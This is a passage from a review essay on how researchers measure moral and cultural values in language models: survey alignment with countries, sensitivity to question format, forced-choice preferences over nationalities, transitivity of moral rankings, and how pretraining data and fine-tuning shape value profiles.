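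Dolan compares the pattern to people's familiar tendency to attribute more virtue to their own group than to outsiders. But crowding could produce much of the pattern without any such belief. Suppose that Nigerians average 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and Canadians 3.6, and that a model gives 4.0 for both. It underestimates the Nigerians by 0.4 and overestimates the Canadians by 0.4, despite treating them alike. The Nigerians' higher average might even reflect a habit of giving high ratings to every statement, in which case the model has failed to reproduce that habit rather than a moral value.

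Crowding can't explain all the errors, though. Models underestimated equality and purity in most countries, whereas a pull towards the true average would make their estimates too low in some countries and too high in others. GPT-3 also made errors that look much more like prejudice. Ramezani and Xu found that, for countries outside the rich West, it rated wife-beating, parents beating their children and political violence as more acceptable than people there do. A model that learned about a country mainly from news of its conflicts might well make that mistake.

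How bad the errors are also depends on how well people would guess other people's answers. Atari points out that liberals and conservatives within one country regularly misjudge each other's values. An American asked to guess Moroccan answers to 36 moral statements might do no better than GPT-4o. However, a researcher who wants to replace Moroccan respondents with a model needs accurate answers, even if an American would guess no better.

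### The same verdict on different grounds

One would expect models' default answers to best match the views of the people who wrote most of the training text. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, tested this with a word-association task instead of a questionnaire. In such a task, people hear a word and give the first other words that come to mind. The researchers compared associations from models trained mostly on English with an existing set from Western English speakers. They started with words that have a clear moral meaning in moral foundations theory and passed that meaning along the links between associated words, so that a word with many links to "cruelty", for example, would take on a negative moral value.

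The method has two advantages over surveys. Having memorised survey results helps a model little here, and the researcher does not have to choose the wording of a moral question. Xiang and colleagues report systematic differences between the moral values derived from people's associations and those derived from the models'. So the models only partly resemble even the group they should resemble most if their values are cultural norms.

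Models' verdicts on particular cases seem to match people's much more closely. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 short moral scenarios from a public collection called ETHICS. They gave the same scenarios to several models without naming a country. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority verdict in 88 to 89 per cent of cases, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

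The researchers also asked people and models for their reasons, and these differed more. In one scenario, somebody asks a driver whether they are supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the scenarios about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant", at 38 per cent, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. Models also cited promise-keeping much less often than people did, and respect and harm more often.

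These differences matter in cases that nobody has tested. Suppose people in a community think it is wrong to leave a wedding early because guests have promised to stay until the end. A guest who made no such promise may leave early. A model that classifies leaving early as wrong because it is disrespectful will classify that guest's departure as wrong too, even though the community's norm doesn't apply.

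The evidence that people and models give different reasons is weaker than the title *Agreement Is Not Alignment* suggests, because the people's reasons also differed from one another's. On a scale from 0 to 1, choices from a list of ten moral principles overlapped by 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two models. The models therefore differed from the people most clearly in how similar their choices were to one another's. The study included only five people, all from a Central European background. Machidon and colleagues also warn that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict.

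### Predicting a real community

Most people in a country never deal with one another, so even a model that perfectly matched a national survey would not match a community. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) used groups whose members do interact. They collected 9,947 comments that members of 207 forums on the discussion site Reddit had posted in 2020 under news articles about COVID-19. For each post, they kept up to five of the direct replies with the most votes from other users. These comments show more than one person's view, because votes are a mild form of the approval that members use to hold one another to a standard.

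Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, commented on each article under three conditions. In the first they saw only the article, and in the second they also saw the forum's name. In the third they were also given the forum's description of itself, and they reasoned about the forum's values before writing. GPT-5 then labelled the tone of the real and simulated comments, for instance as sarcastic or angry, and each tone counted as a positive, negative or mixed attitude.

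The models reproduced a forum's general character better when told which forum it was, ranking the forums more accurately by how positive their comments were on average and by how varied their tones were. This is the best evidence here for steering models by group, and it agrees with Luther and Brown's finding that naming a country moved most models closer to that country.

The gain almost disappeared at the level of single articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the real attitude in 63 per cent of cases without the forum's name and 62 per cent with it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 59 to 63 per cent. There was little room for improvement, since even the most popular real comment matched the forum's overall attitude only 68 per cent of the time. Tone is more revealing, because the fullest prompt corrected how often Gemini 2.5 Pro was sarcastic but not where. About 22 per cent of the real comments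 were sarcastic, compared with 37 per cent of the model's without the forum's name and 22 per cent with the fullest prompt. Yet the share of its comments whose tone matched any of the real ones under the same article fell from 36 to 31 per cent.

When Wen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each forum's name, its tone became more accurate for 79 forums and less accurate for 85.

A reaction to pandemic news is not always a moral judgement, and a forum's members may mock a minister's speech without having any norm about ministers. But norms apply to particular situations, which members have to recognise. A newcomer who had learned only that a forum is sarcastic about a fifth of the time would not know when sarcasm is acceptable, and would soon joke under a report of somebody's death.

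## Do the values stay the same when the question is put differently?

GPT-4o's scores correlated with the World Values Survey at 0.50 in one study and 0.89 in another. The two methods gave such different results for the same model that part of any value profile may be a measurement artefact.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind survey-based studies of models: stability, extrapolability and steerability. Stability means that a model stays close to the same culture when the format of the questions changes but their meaning does not. Extrapolability means that a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others. Steerability means that a prompt can reliably make a model answer as people from a given culture would. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral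 Large, which newer models have since replaced.

### Turning the answer options upside down

To test whether a model's answers are stable, Khan and colleagues took 180 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew surveys, each with four answer options and results for 15 countries. They made two changes that don't affect the questions' meaning. One reversed the order of the options, so that "very important" came either first or last among the answers to "How important is religion in your life?" The other had the model reply with the full text of an option instead of its number.

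To judge whether a change in the answers was large, they compared it with the differences between countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Neighbouring options on a four-point question are 0.33 apart, so a model that moved one option in the same direction on about a third of the questions would shift its average by about 0.11. All five models' answers changed significantly with the format, and the shift was often larger than 0.114. Reversing the list of options could therefore make a model's answers resemble those of a different country. But 0.114 is a typical difference between countries, not the largest, so a shift of this size is much more likely to hide the difference between similar countries than between very different ones.

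Khan and colleagues also looked for values that models might show unprompted. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in pairs with opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters, and their preferences changed on several dimensions when they rated the letters separately instead of side by side, or when the prompt called them a career coach instead of a hiring manager. Having to give reasons first had a large effect on long-term orientation (0.770) and almost none on power distance (0.015). Preferences on power distance hardly changed under most of the variations, so some expressed values are much more stable than others.

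### From one issue to the rest, and from a prompt to a country

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had each model answer Hofstede's questionnaire as a typical person from 13 of 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, and then again using only some of the dimensions. Groupings based on one or two dimensions matched the full grouping little better than random groupings would. The published scores of real countries gave much the same result, so the problem lies more with the questionnaire than with the models. If a model matches Japan on individualism, a researcher can't assume that it matches Japan on the other dimensions.

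Khan and colleagues tested steerability by telling the models to answer the 180 questions as people from each of the 15 countries, then measuring how far the answers were from the real ones. On average, a model's answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. The ratio fell to 1.94 when they had software search for a better prompt, using half of the questions and the human answers to them. Even then, a researcher with no data from Pakistan, for example, would on average have got closer by using another country's survey results than by asking a model to answer as a Pakistani.

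The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. A country's result averages thousands of people, which pulls it towards the middle of the scale, whereas a model at temperature zero picks one option. If Pakistanis average 0.6 on some question, a Pakistani who answers 1 is 0.4 away from their country's average, and might well be further from it than the Brazilian average is. The result doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.90 in *EvalMORAAL*, because a correlation doesn't measure how far off the scores are overall.

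Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, shows that how closely a model matches people can depend heavily on whether researchers take one answer or many. Four small models answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey, and Libovický calculated the average squared difference between their answers and people's. Between countries, this difference ranged from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). A Mistral model that reasoned before answering was 0.022 from the Americans when the software drew its words at random according to their probabilities, but 0.188 away, nearly three times the gap between Germany and Iran, when the software always took the most probable word.

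A model can match a population's average answers without matching how people's opinions go together. For instance, people who want religion to play a larger part in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how strongly answers to each pair of questions were linked, across people and across a model's runs, and compared the two patterns. The distance between the patterns of two human populations was between 0.64 and 0.95. For the Mistral set-up that matched Americans so well question by question, it was 1.62, partly because its answers were too tightly linked. That set-up would therefore have been a poor guide to which views Americans tend to hold together.

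### Does GPT-4o value lives by nationality?

Some researchers think that models do have stable values, which direct questions fail to bring out. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose repeatedly between two outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or another number elsewhere. From the choices they estimated a curve for each country,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

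where U is how much the model values saving N lives there, and a and b are numbers fitted to its choices. Setting two countries' curves equal gives an exchange rate. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 0.69 higher for country B, then two lives in A are worth one in B, since ln(2) is 0.69. By this method, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

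Khan and colleagues suspected that the result came from forcing the model to choose. They used the same 11 countries and the same model, GPT-4o, and asked whether it would rather save a person from one country or a person from another. They asked about every pair in both orders, three times. When each of the four answer options favoured one country or the other, GPT-4o again ranked some nationalities above others. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", it chose that option every time.

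Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They write that asking a model outright whether it prefers one country's people may produce a denial, and that the preference appears only in the overall pattern of its choices. Similarly, an employer may sincerely say that men and women are equally good candidates but still appoint the man whenever a man and a woman seem equally qualified. To address the suspicion that the model merely favours whichever option comes first, they ask each question in both orders and average the results, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. They regard always picking the first option as one way to express indifference when a choice is compulsory.

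The re-test has another gap, because Khan and colleagues always compared one life with one life and averaged the ratings without fitting curves. A slight leaning can settle a choice between equal numbers of lives, but it should stop mattering once the numbers differ. If GPT-4o would let two Americans die to save one Pakistani, its preference is stronger than a tie-breaker. So the re-test makes it doubtful that GPT-4o values one American life less than one Pakistani life, but it doesn't explain the exchange rates.

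The meaning of "No preference" is also unclear. It could be a moral judgement that every life counts the same, or the safest reply for a model whose post-training discouraged controversial answers. Varying the numbers would help here too. A model that values all lives equally should choose to save two people over one wherever they live, while a model avoiding the subject would keep choosing "No preference".

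*Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their values and allowed two kinds of neutral answer, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 per cent across models, and Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends". "Equal Preference" is a position, but "Depends" means that more information is needed, which may be the best reply to a moral question stated in one line. A questionnaire with only two options records either answer as a preference for one side.

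Another approach is to look for effects of these preferences outside the forced choices used to measure them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether preferences fitted to a model's choices act as incentives. In 8,400 blind comparisons of quality, models' work was no better overall when it was on behalf of an outcome they valued highly, even though the outcomes were far apart in fitted value. This is only weak evidence against the preferences, because a person can care deeply about strangers abroad without writing a better essay on their behalf. But it leaves the forced choices as the main evidence that the preferences exist.

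Whether the ranking of nationalities is an artefact may therefore depend on the claim it is used to support. The ranking is good evidence that GPT-4o favours some nationalities when it has to choose, but poor evidence that it considers some people's lives to be worth less.

### Can a model put wrongs in order?

A person who weighs moral considerations against each other should be able to rank several wrongs by how bad they are. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system choosing a military target. Striking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B would destroy an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. If the system judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, it might give a respectable reason for each judgement, but no ranking of the three wrongs is consistent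 with all of them. Judgements that never form such a cycle are called transitive.

Wasson and colleagues tested five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4. They used one-sentence descriptions of wrongs that break one of seven principles, among them loyalty, fairness, sanctity and care for people's physical safety. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and the researchers prepared six sets of pairs, from the most to the least severe wrongs. They presented each set in two orders, which gave 12 sets per model and 60 altogether. The model had to answer "1" or "2" to say which wrong was worse. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each number as the first thing it would write, rather than collecting its answers.

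In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking, meaning that in every pair it gave the higher-ranked wrong a probability of at least 50%. Only 8 sets passed when the threshold was 90%, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Even the weaker result shows a good deal of structure in the models' choices, because tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce choices that fit some ranking in only about 1 in 416 sets.

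The researchers also considered that a model might draw on several rankings. This would fit the account that a chatbot can play many characters, if each character ranked the wrongs firmly but differently. A mixture of rankings can't produce every pattern of answers, though. If every character thinks A worse than B and B worse than C, then every character must think A worse than C, so the model can't give even odds on that pair. Only 13 of the 60 sets could have come from any mixture of rankings.

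Reversing the order of the two wrongs in each pair had the largest effect, changing the ranking, or the places where a ranking failed, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, causing physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. Swapping the same two sentences changes nothing morally relevant, whereas severe and mild wrongs could reasonably be ranked differently because the examples differ.

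None of this was visible once Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models then had a clear ranking, with physical harm first and disloyalty last, much as people rank them. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any single set. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

| Probability of judging | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
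|---|---|---|---|
| harm worse than desecration | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| desecration worse than disloyalty | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| harm worse than disloyalty | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Resulting order, worst first | none (a cycle) | desecration, harm, disloyalty | harm, desecration, disloyalty |

Harm ranks first in the averages, although set 1 contains no ranking and desecration ranks first in set 2. Many studies of models' values average in this way. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, followed the usual advice to ask a question in both orders and take the mean. This removes a preference for the first option, but it can also create a ranking that the model never applied.

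The test has two important limits. Wasson and colleagues switched off reasoning in every model, and the first symbol of a model's answer may not match the answer it would give after reasoning. They also had to leave out models whose probabilities are not available, such as Anthropic's Claude.

### Scores that move and rankings that mostly hold

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable result by testing whether models keep their places relative to one another, rather than whether each model's score stays the same. Twenty models chose between two defensible actions in each of 224 short situations based on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. One action was more traditional or obedient, and the other was more secular or independent. The situations covered seven themes, such as family and work, and gave the model four roles, in which it advised someone,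 acted for a user, chose on a person's behalf or judged another person's behaviour.

The scores changed a lot. Across all the models, the share of secular or independent choices was 57 per cent when the model acted for a user and 80 per cent when it judged someone else's behaviour. The theme mattered almost as much, with 55 per cent for science and 76 per cent for family. The models' ranking changed less, as these four show. The figures are the share of answers that chose the second option, which was usually the secular or independent one.

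| Model | Advising | Acting for a user | Choosing for someone | Judging behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.843 | 0.785 | 0.846 | 0.880 |
| YandexGPT | 0.691 | 0.518 | 0.615 | 0.843 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.661 | 0.679 | 0.544 | 0.750 |
| GPT-5 | 0.585 | 0.484 | 0.542 | 0.718 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores between 0.16 and 0.30 higher than GPT-5 in every role. A model's score can be thought of as its own tendency, plus an effect of the role that is similar for every model, plus a remainder specific to that model in that role. Subtracting one model's score from another's in the same role removes the shared effect. If the remainder is small compared with the difference between the models, their order is real even though neither score means much alone.

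Changing the role can, however, change how a model compares with a country, because the country's score stays the same. If country A scored 0.60 and country B 0.75, GPT-5 would be closer to A when advising and closer to B when judging. Didenko and colleagues do not place their models on the map of countries, partly because the two kinds of score have different units.

The remainder isn't always small. YandexGPT ranks above DeepSeek in three of the four roles and well below it in the other. T-Lite, a Russian model, went from 19th place to 4th on the axis from obedience to independence. Didenko and colleagues calculated an average correlation between the four rankings of 0.65 on that axis and 0.35 on the axis from sacred to secular values. Both are clearly better than chance, but 0.35 is low, and the order is consistent mainly at the top and bottom.

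A ranking of models can also stay the same across roles because some models habitually choose the option in a particular position. GYROval always presented its options in the same order, and among the 141 items whose direction the researchers could identify automatically, the secular or independent option came second in 129. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore look secular and independent in every role. An early trial found no substantial effect of option order, but its details are lost. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) reversed the options and found that order affected the choices of every model with enough data to test. The strongest leanings towards the first and second options were 0.27 apart, nearly as much as the 0.29 between GYROval's highest and lowest models. The two studies used mostly different models, so this doesn't show that habit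 produced GYROval's ranking, but only a re-run with the options swapped could rule it out.

The order of groups within one model may also hold when the prompt changes. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared the advice on personal conflicts that eight models gave in 12 languages with the advice they gave when playing speakers of those languages. If the models recommended confrontation more often in a language, they also tended to recommend it more often when playing its speakers. Overall, they recommended it more often when playing speakers than when answering in the languages themselves.

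### Questionnaires, choices and free text

In the studies described so far, the model always picked from a list. Chetvergov and colleagues compared four ways of finding a model's priorities among Schwartz's ten values. They gave 35 versions of openly available models a standard 40-item questionnaire and, separately, 5,144 situations in which the model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between two of them, or wrote its own answer. Other models then scored the written answers for the values in them.

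The rankings of the ten values from the questionnaire and from the written answers were almost uncorrelated (0.04). But only 14 model versions had usable data for this comparison, and some of the mismatch may come from the subject matter, because the questionnaire describes imaginary people while the written answers concern particular dilemmas. When the situations were the same, the correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and written answers, and 0.43 between ratings and written answers. Format alone therefore makes a considerable difference, but a much smaller one than the difference between the questionnaire and the written answers.

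For example, GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, gave its highest rating to a response that offered support and financial advice, but when it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. When the model wrote its own answer, it discussed legal options, safety and regaining control, so averaging the three results would produce a profile that fits none of them.

Scoring written answers is uncertain. One automatic scorer found no value in almost half of them, and another found several values in nearly every one. Poor scoring would lower the correlations even if the model's values were perfectly steady. Comparing the model's ratings with its choices doesn't require a scorer, and the two agreed moderately well. In the 17 versions with enough data, the model typically chose the response it had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

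Advice is closer to how people use these models. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which values they would encourage in a given dilemma and then had them write advice to the person concerned. On a measure where 1 means that the advice encouraged and discouraged exactly the values the model had named, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.48, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. When the models reasoned about values before writing, the match got worse in three of them and improved slightly in the fourth, Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice.

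A model can be inconsistent in this way without changing its judgement. In Wu, Zheng and colleagues' *VALCON* (2026), models wrote examples meant to follow or break a moral principle, and later judged the same examples without being told where they came from. One Qwen model disagreed with its own intended label 29 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.1 less than 1 per cent. When people checked 200 disagreements from across the models, they found that the model had failed to write the intended kind of example in 82 per cent of them and had reversed its judgement in only 15 per cent.

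### People are inconsistent too

Defenders of value profiles can reply that people also change their answers with the wording, and nobody concludes that people have no values. The best evidence for this reply is in *Knowing But Not Doing*, by Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026). They gave Schwartz's questionnaire to ten models and 47 Americans, then had them choose between actions in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The values in the questionnaire correlated with the values behind the choices at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Some dilemmas came up twice with the options in a different order, and the people gave the same answer only 69 per cent of the time.

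The models were more consistent than the people in some respects. Rewording the instructions changed the models' questionnaire scores by about 9 per cent on average, but their choices in dilemmas by only 2.5 per cent. So inconsistency between questionnaire answers and behaviour can't by itself show that a model's values are artefacts, unless people's values are artefacts too.

Models still differ from people in important ways, one of which is the size of the distortion. Many questionnaires include pairs of statements with opposite meanings, such as "I like to be in charge" and "I avoid being in charge". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. Meyer and colleagues, as reported by Didenko and colleagues, compared 56 models with two large human samples on 29 questionnaires. Scores on the opposed sets of statements had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 in people, but between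 0.61 and 0.81 in models, so models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite. Habits of responding, such as a tendency to agree, accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in people's answers and 81 to 90 per cent in models'. Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether order effects are larger in models than in people, but they note that people's moral choices have passed tests of transitivity like the ones they used.

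Asking a model the same question many times also corrects fewer errors than asking many people. One person's misreading barely changes the result of a survey of a thousand, but a model's misreading may recur in every run. More runs make the average more precise but no less dependent on the question's wording. In *GYROval*, most models answered each item 30 times at temperature zero, and a typical model gave the same answer over 99 per cent of the time, so its 6,750 answers contained about as much information as 225.

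The most important difference between people and models is that people have lives outside the survey. Bursztyn and colleagues, for example, could compare Saudi men's answers with what the men then did about their wives' work. Even if the survey had been wrong about a man's opinion, he would still have had one. When a model's ratings, choices and advice disagree, it isn't clear that the model has a single set of values that one method measures better than the others.

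Researchers have also looked for consistent values in models' internal activity. Didenko and colleagues found patterns of activity in four small models that accompanied secular or independent choices, and artificially adding these patterns reversed between 50 and 100 per cent of the choices. However, the secular or independent option was nearly always listed second, so the patterns might represent "choose the second option" rather than a value. Chetvergov and colleagues used models' internal activity to predict which response the models would choose. Predictors trained on one collection of dilemmas did no better than chance on another, as one would expect if the models did not apply the same general priorities to both.

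## Where in the data and training do the values come from?

When a model's ratings, choices and advice disagree, asking it more questions won't settle what it values. But someone who controls the training can find out why it leans one way by training two copies that differ in a single stage and comparing their answers. This applies the test of the two villages to real models. Outsiders can't retrain the leading commercial models, so most of the experiments use small models that anyone can download and train further.

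### A government's words in the corpus

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced what they call state-coordinated media from its source into language models. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

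They then looked for long runs of the same words in CulturaX, an open corpus of web text with about 189 million Chinese documents. Over 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that name political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

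Companies seldom publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised phrases typical of state-coordinated articles. Given the first ten words of these 20-word phrases, the models correctly completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them. The articles, or copies of them, were therefore very probably in the training data.

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, they continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese. They made separate versions using scripted articles, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and other Chinese web pages from CulturaX. They then post-trained each version in English and compared its answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's. If the extra text had made no difference, the new version would have given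 the answer more favourable to the government about half the time. The version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles did so almost 80 per cent of the time.

The other two training sets moved the answers in the same direction, but less, so part of the effect comes from Chinese web text in general and part from the scripts. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

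Waight and colleagues found the same pattern across 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. They asked commercial models about each country's politics in that language and in English. The less free a country's press was, the more often the models answered more favourably in the local language than in English. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the experiment with Llama 2, but one would expect it if the same thing happens outside China.

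The questions in these tests were about leaders, institutions and political systems, so none of the tests measured moral values. A person who admires a government may hold any opinion about divorce. The Llama 2 experiment does establish that a modest amount of text can change what a model evaluates favourably, which must be possible if the cultural reading is correct.

Ordinary moral talk may not have as much influence. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its main ideas in the same words, and uses a language that is scarce in the corpus and spoken mainly in one country. A church that publishes its catechism on hundreds of websites might qualify, but neighbours who argue about what they owe their parents mostly don't publish anything, and they don't all use the same phrases.

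The matched documents also show why text in a language can misrepresent what its speakers think. Only 12 per cent of them came from a known government or news site. The rest were elsewhere on the web, where readers, and developers who select texts by source, may have no way to tell who first wrote them. Suppose 40 residents of a town post their opinions of a new law, 30 against and 10 in favour. The mayor's office then writes a statement in favour, which 60 websites publish. The corpus now contains 70 documents for the law and 30 against, although three-quarters of the residents who wrote about it oppose it. The gap grows if the mayor can also have critical posts removed.

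If a model learned to praise the law from this corpus, its praise would be a data artefact if taken as evidence of what the residents think. But the residents read those websites too. If the statement has since persuaded some of them, the model's answer is some evidence of their opinions, as it was when the village and the model learned from the same sermons. To find out whether it has persuaded them, a researcher would have to ask the residents in a way that let them answer without fear.

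### Moral concepts before post-training

Research on how models store moral concepts bears more directly on morality than questions about governments do. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines three OLMo models, open models from the research lab Ai2, that had only been pretrained. Each model turns a text into a list of numbers (2,048 in the smallest model), which can be thought of as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

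Reblitz-Richardson took 40 sentences about each of six moral foundations (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and paired each sentence with a similar but morally neutral one. For each foundation, a simple program then found the direction in the space that best separated the moral sentences from the neutral ones. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with each other, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and grammaticality. The models therefore distinguish the foundations but also store something the foundations share, which could be morality or just emotional charge.

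This arrangement forms early in training. In the smallest model, the average cosine was 0.06 before training, 0.34 after 5,000 steps and 0.29 after 36,000.

Moral foundations theory predicts two clusters: care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups together. The models' directions did not form these clusters, and the most consistent pairing, care with sanctity, joins a concept from each. But the test could not have detected the clusters at the usual level of statistical significance. Six concepts can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the theory would occur by chance one time in ten.

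Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the geometry of moral concepts reflects corpus statistics, roughly which words and ideas tend to appear together. This is plausible because these models had no post-training that could have produced the pattern. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) also treats word co-occurrence as a primary factor in how models arrange concepts in general. But Reblitz-Richardson did not measure the corpus, and all three models learned from similar text. A direct test would be to train the same model on a different corpus and check whether care still pairs with sanctity.

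Even if the conclusion is right, the way a model arranges concepts is different from the judgements it makes. A model has to recognise that a sentence is about loyalty whether it goes on to praise that loyalty or condemn it.

### How much cultural text the later stages contain

Pretraining exposes a model to a wider range of text than any other stage of training. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the text at each stage is recognisably about some culture, using a language model to label 5.6 million texts from ten datasets. A question about the festival of Baisakh Purnima counted as cultural, as did a British user's complaint about Brexit.

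Culturally marked texts made up 65 per cent of the pretraining sample from CulturaX, 12 per cent of the instruction data that developers use for supervised fine-tuning, and under 1 per cent of the reasoning data that they use to train models to work through problems. The share was 18 per cent in the preference data, which developers normally use after the instruction data, so the decline isn't consistent, although Sahu and colleagues describe it that way. The mix of subjects explains most of this variation.

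| | Pretraining | Instruction | Preference | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural share of all texts | 65% | 12% | 18% | 0.8% |
| Cultural share of humanities and arts texts | 88% | 49% | 36% | 26% |
| Cultural share of social science texts | 87% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| Mathematics as a share of all texts | 0.1% | 42% | 4% | 89% |

The preference data have a lower cultural share than the instruction data in seven of the eleven subject areas. But their overall share is higher because they contain far less mathematics, where hardly anything is cultural.

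Some of the drop after pretraining is a measurement artefact. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents from the pretraining corpus but only the users' prompts from the later datasets, and a long document is much more likely to mention a festival or a country than a short question. Their pretraining sample also gave 80 languages far more equal shares than they have in a typical corpus, with only about an eighth of the texts in English. The labels are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the labelling model's agreement with the majority of human annotators was 0.61 for Hindi, 0.27 for English and 0.11 for traditional Chinese. The annotators did not agree much with one another either.

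These problems could hardly explain a fall from 65 per cent to under 1 per cent. Post-training data can also include many cultural texts. In the Aya dataset, for which volunteers in many countries wrote instructions in their own languages, 68 per cent of the texts are cultural.

The later stages may still have a substantial effect on values. Most of the texts that count as cultural are about facts, names, food and holidays, which a model can learn without learning what anyone thinks is right. A user's question about whether to report a colleague mentions no culture, but the answer that a developer pairs with it teaches the model a moral judgement.

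### Fine-tuning sets the profile

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' judgements changed during post-training. They used prompts written by people in 75 countries to prepare 550 questions across 11 topics, including whether a country should stop immigration. At regular points in the training of four small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, they collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The averages of these estimates for each topic form a small value profile, and the change in the averages between the start and end of a training stage shows how far that stage moved the profile.

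The study compared two popular datasets for supervised fine-tuning: WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The datasets differ in the same way, as about 72 per cent of the relevant texts in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

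These two models started from the same base model and differed only in their fine-tuning data, so the difference between their profiles must come from that data. The people who assembled the datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and had no particular view of immigration to pass on. A researcher who had only the finished models might easily have described one as more welcoming to immigrants and looked for the country it resembled.

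Next, Bhatia and colleagues applied preference optimisation, using two common datasets. They report that this barely changed the profile, which is fair for some topics but overstated for others. On abortion, no average changed by more than 0.13. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 with one training method and 0.27 with another, which is more than Alpaca had added to support for immigration.

The changes were mostly modest because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same side and differ in length, tone or style. If two answers both favour immigration and raters choose the politer one, the model learns to be polite. One of Neuman and colleagues' explanations for how models rank care and fairness is that raters reward inclusive language. The similarity between the answers counts against this explanation, at least if rewarding inclusive language is supposed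 to change which side a model takes.

To check that the data were responsible, Bhatia and colleagues had a larger model write 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then marked the supporting answers as preferred, and compared three methods:

- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Support for immigration rose by 0.53.
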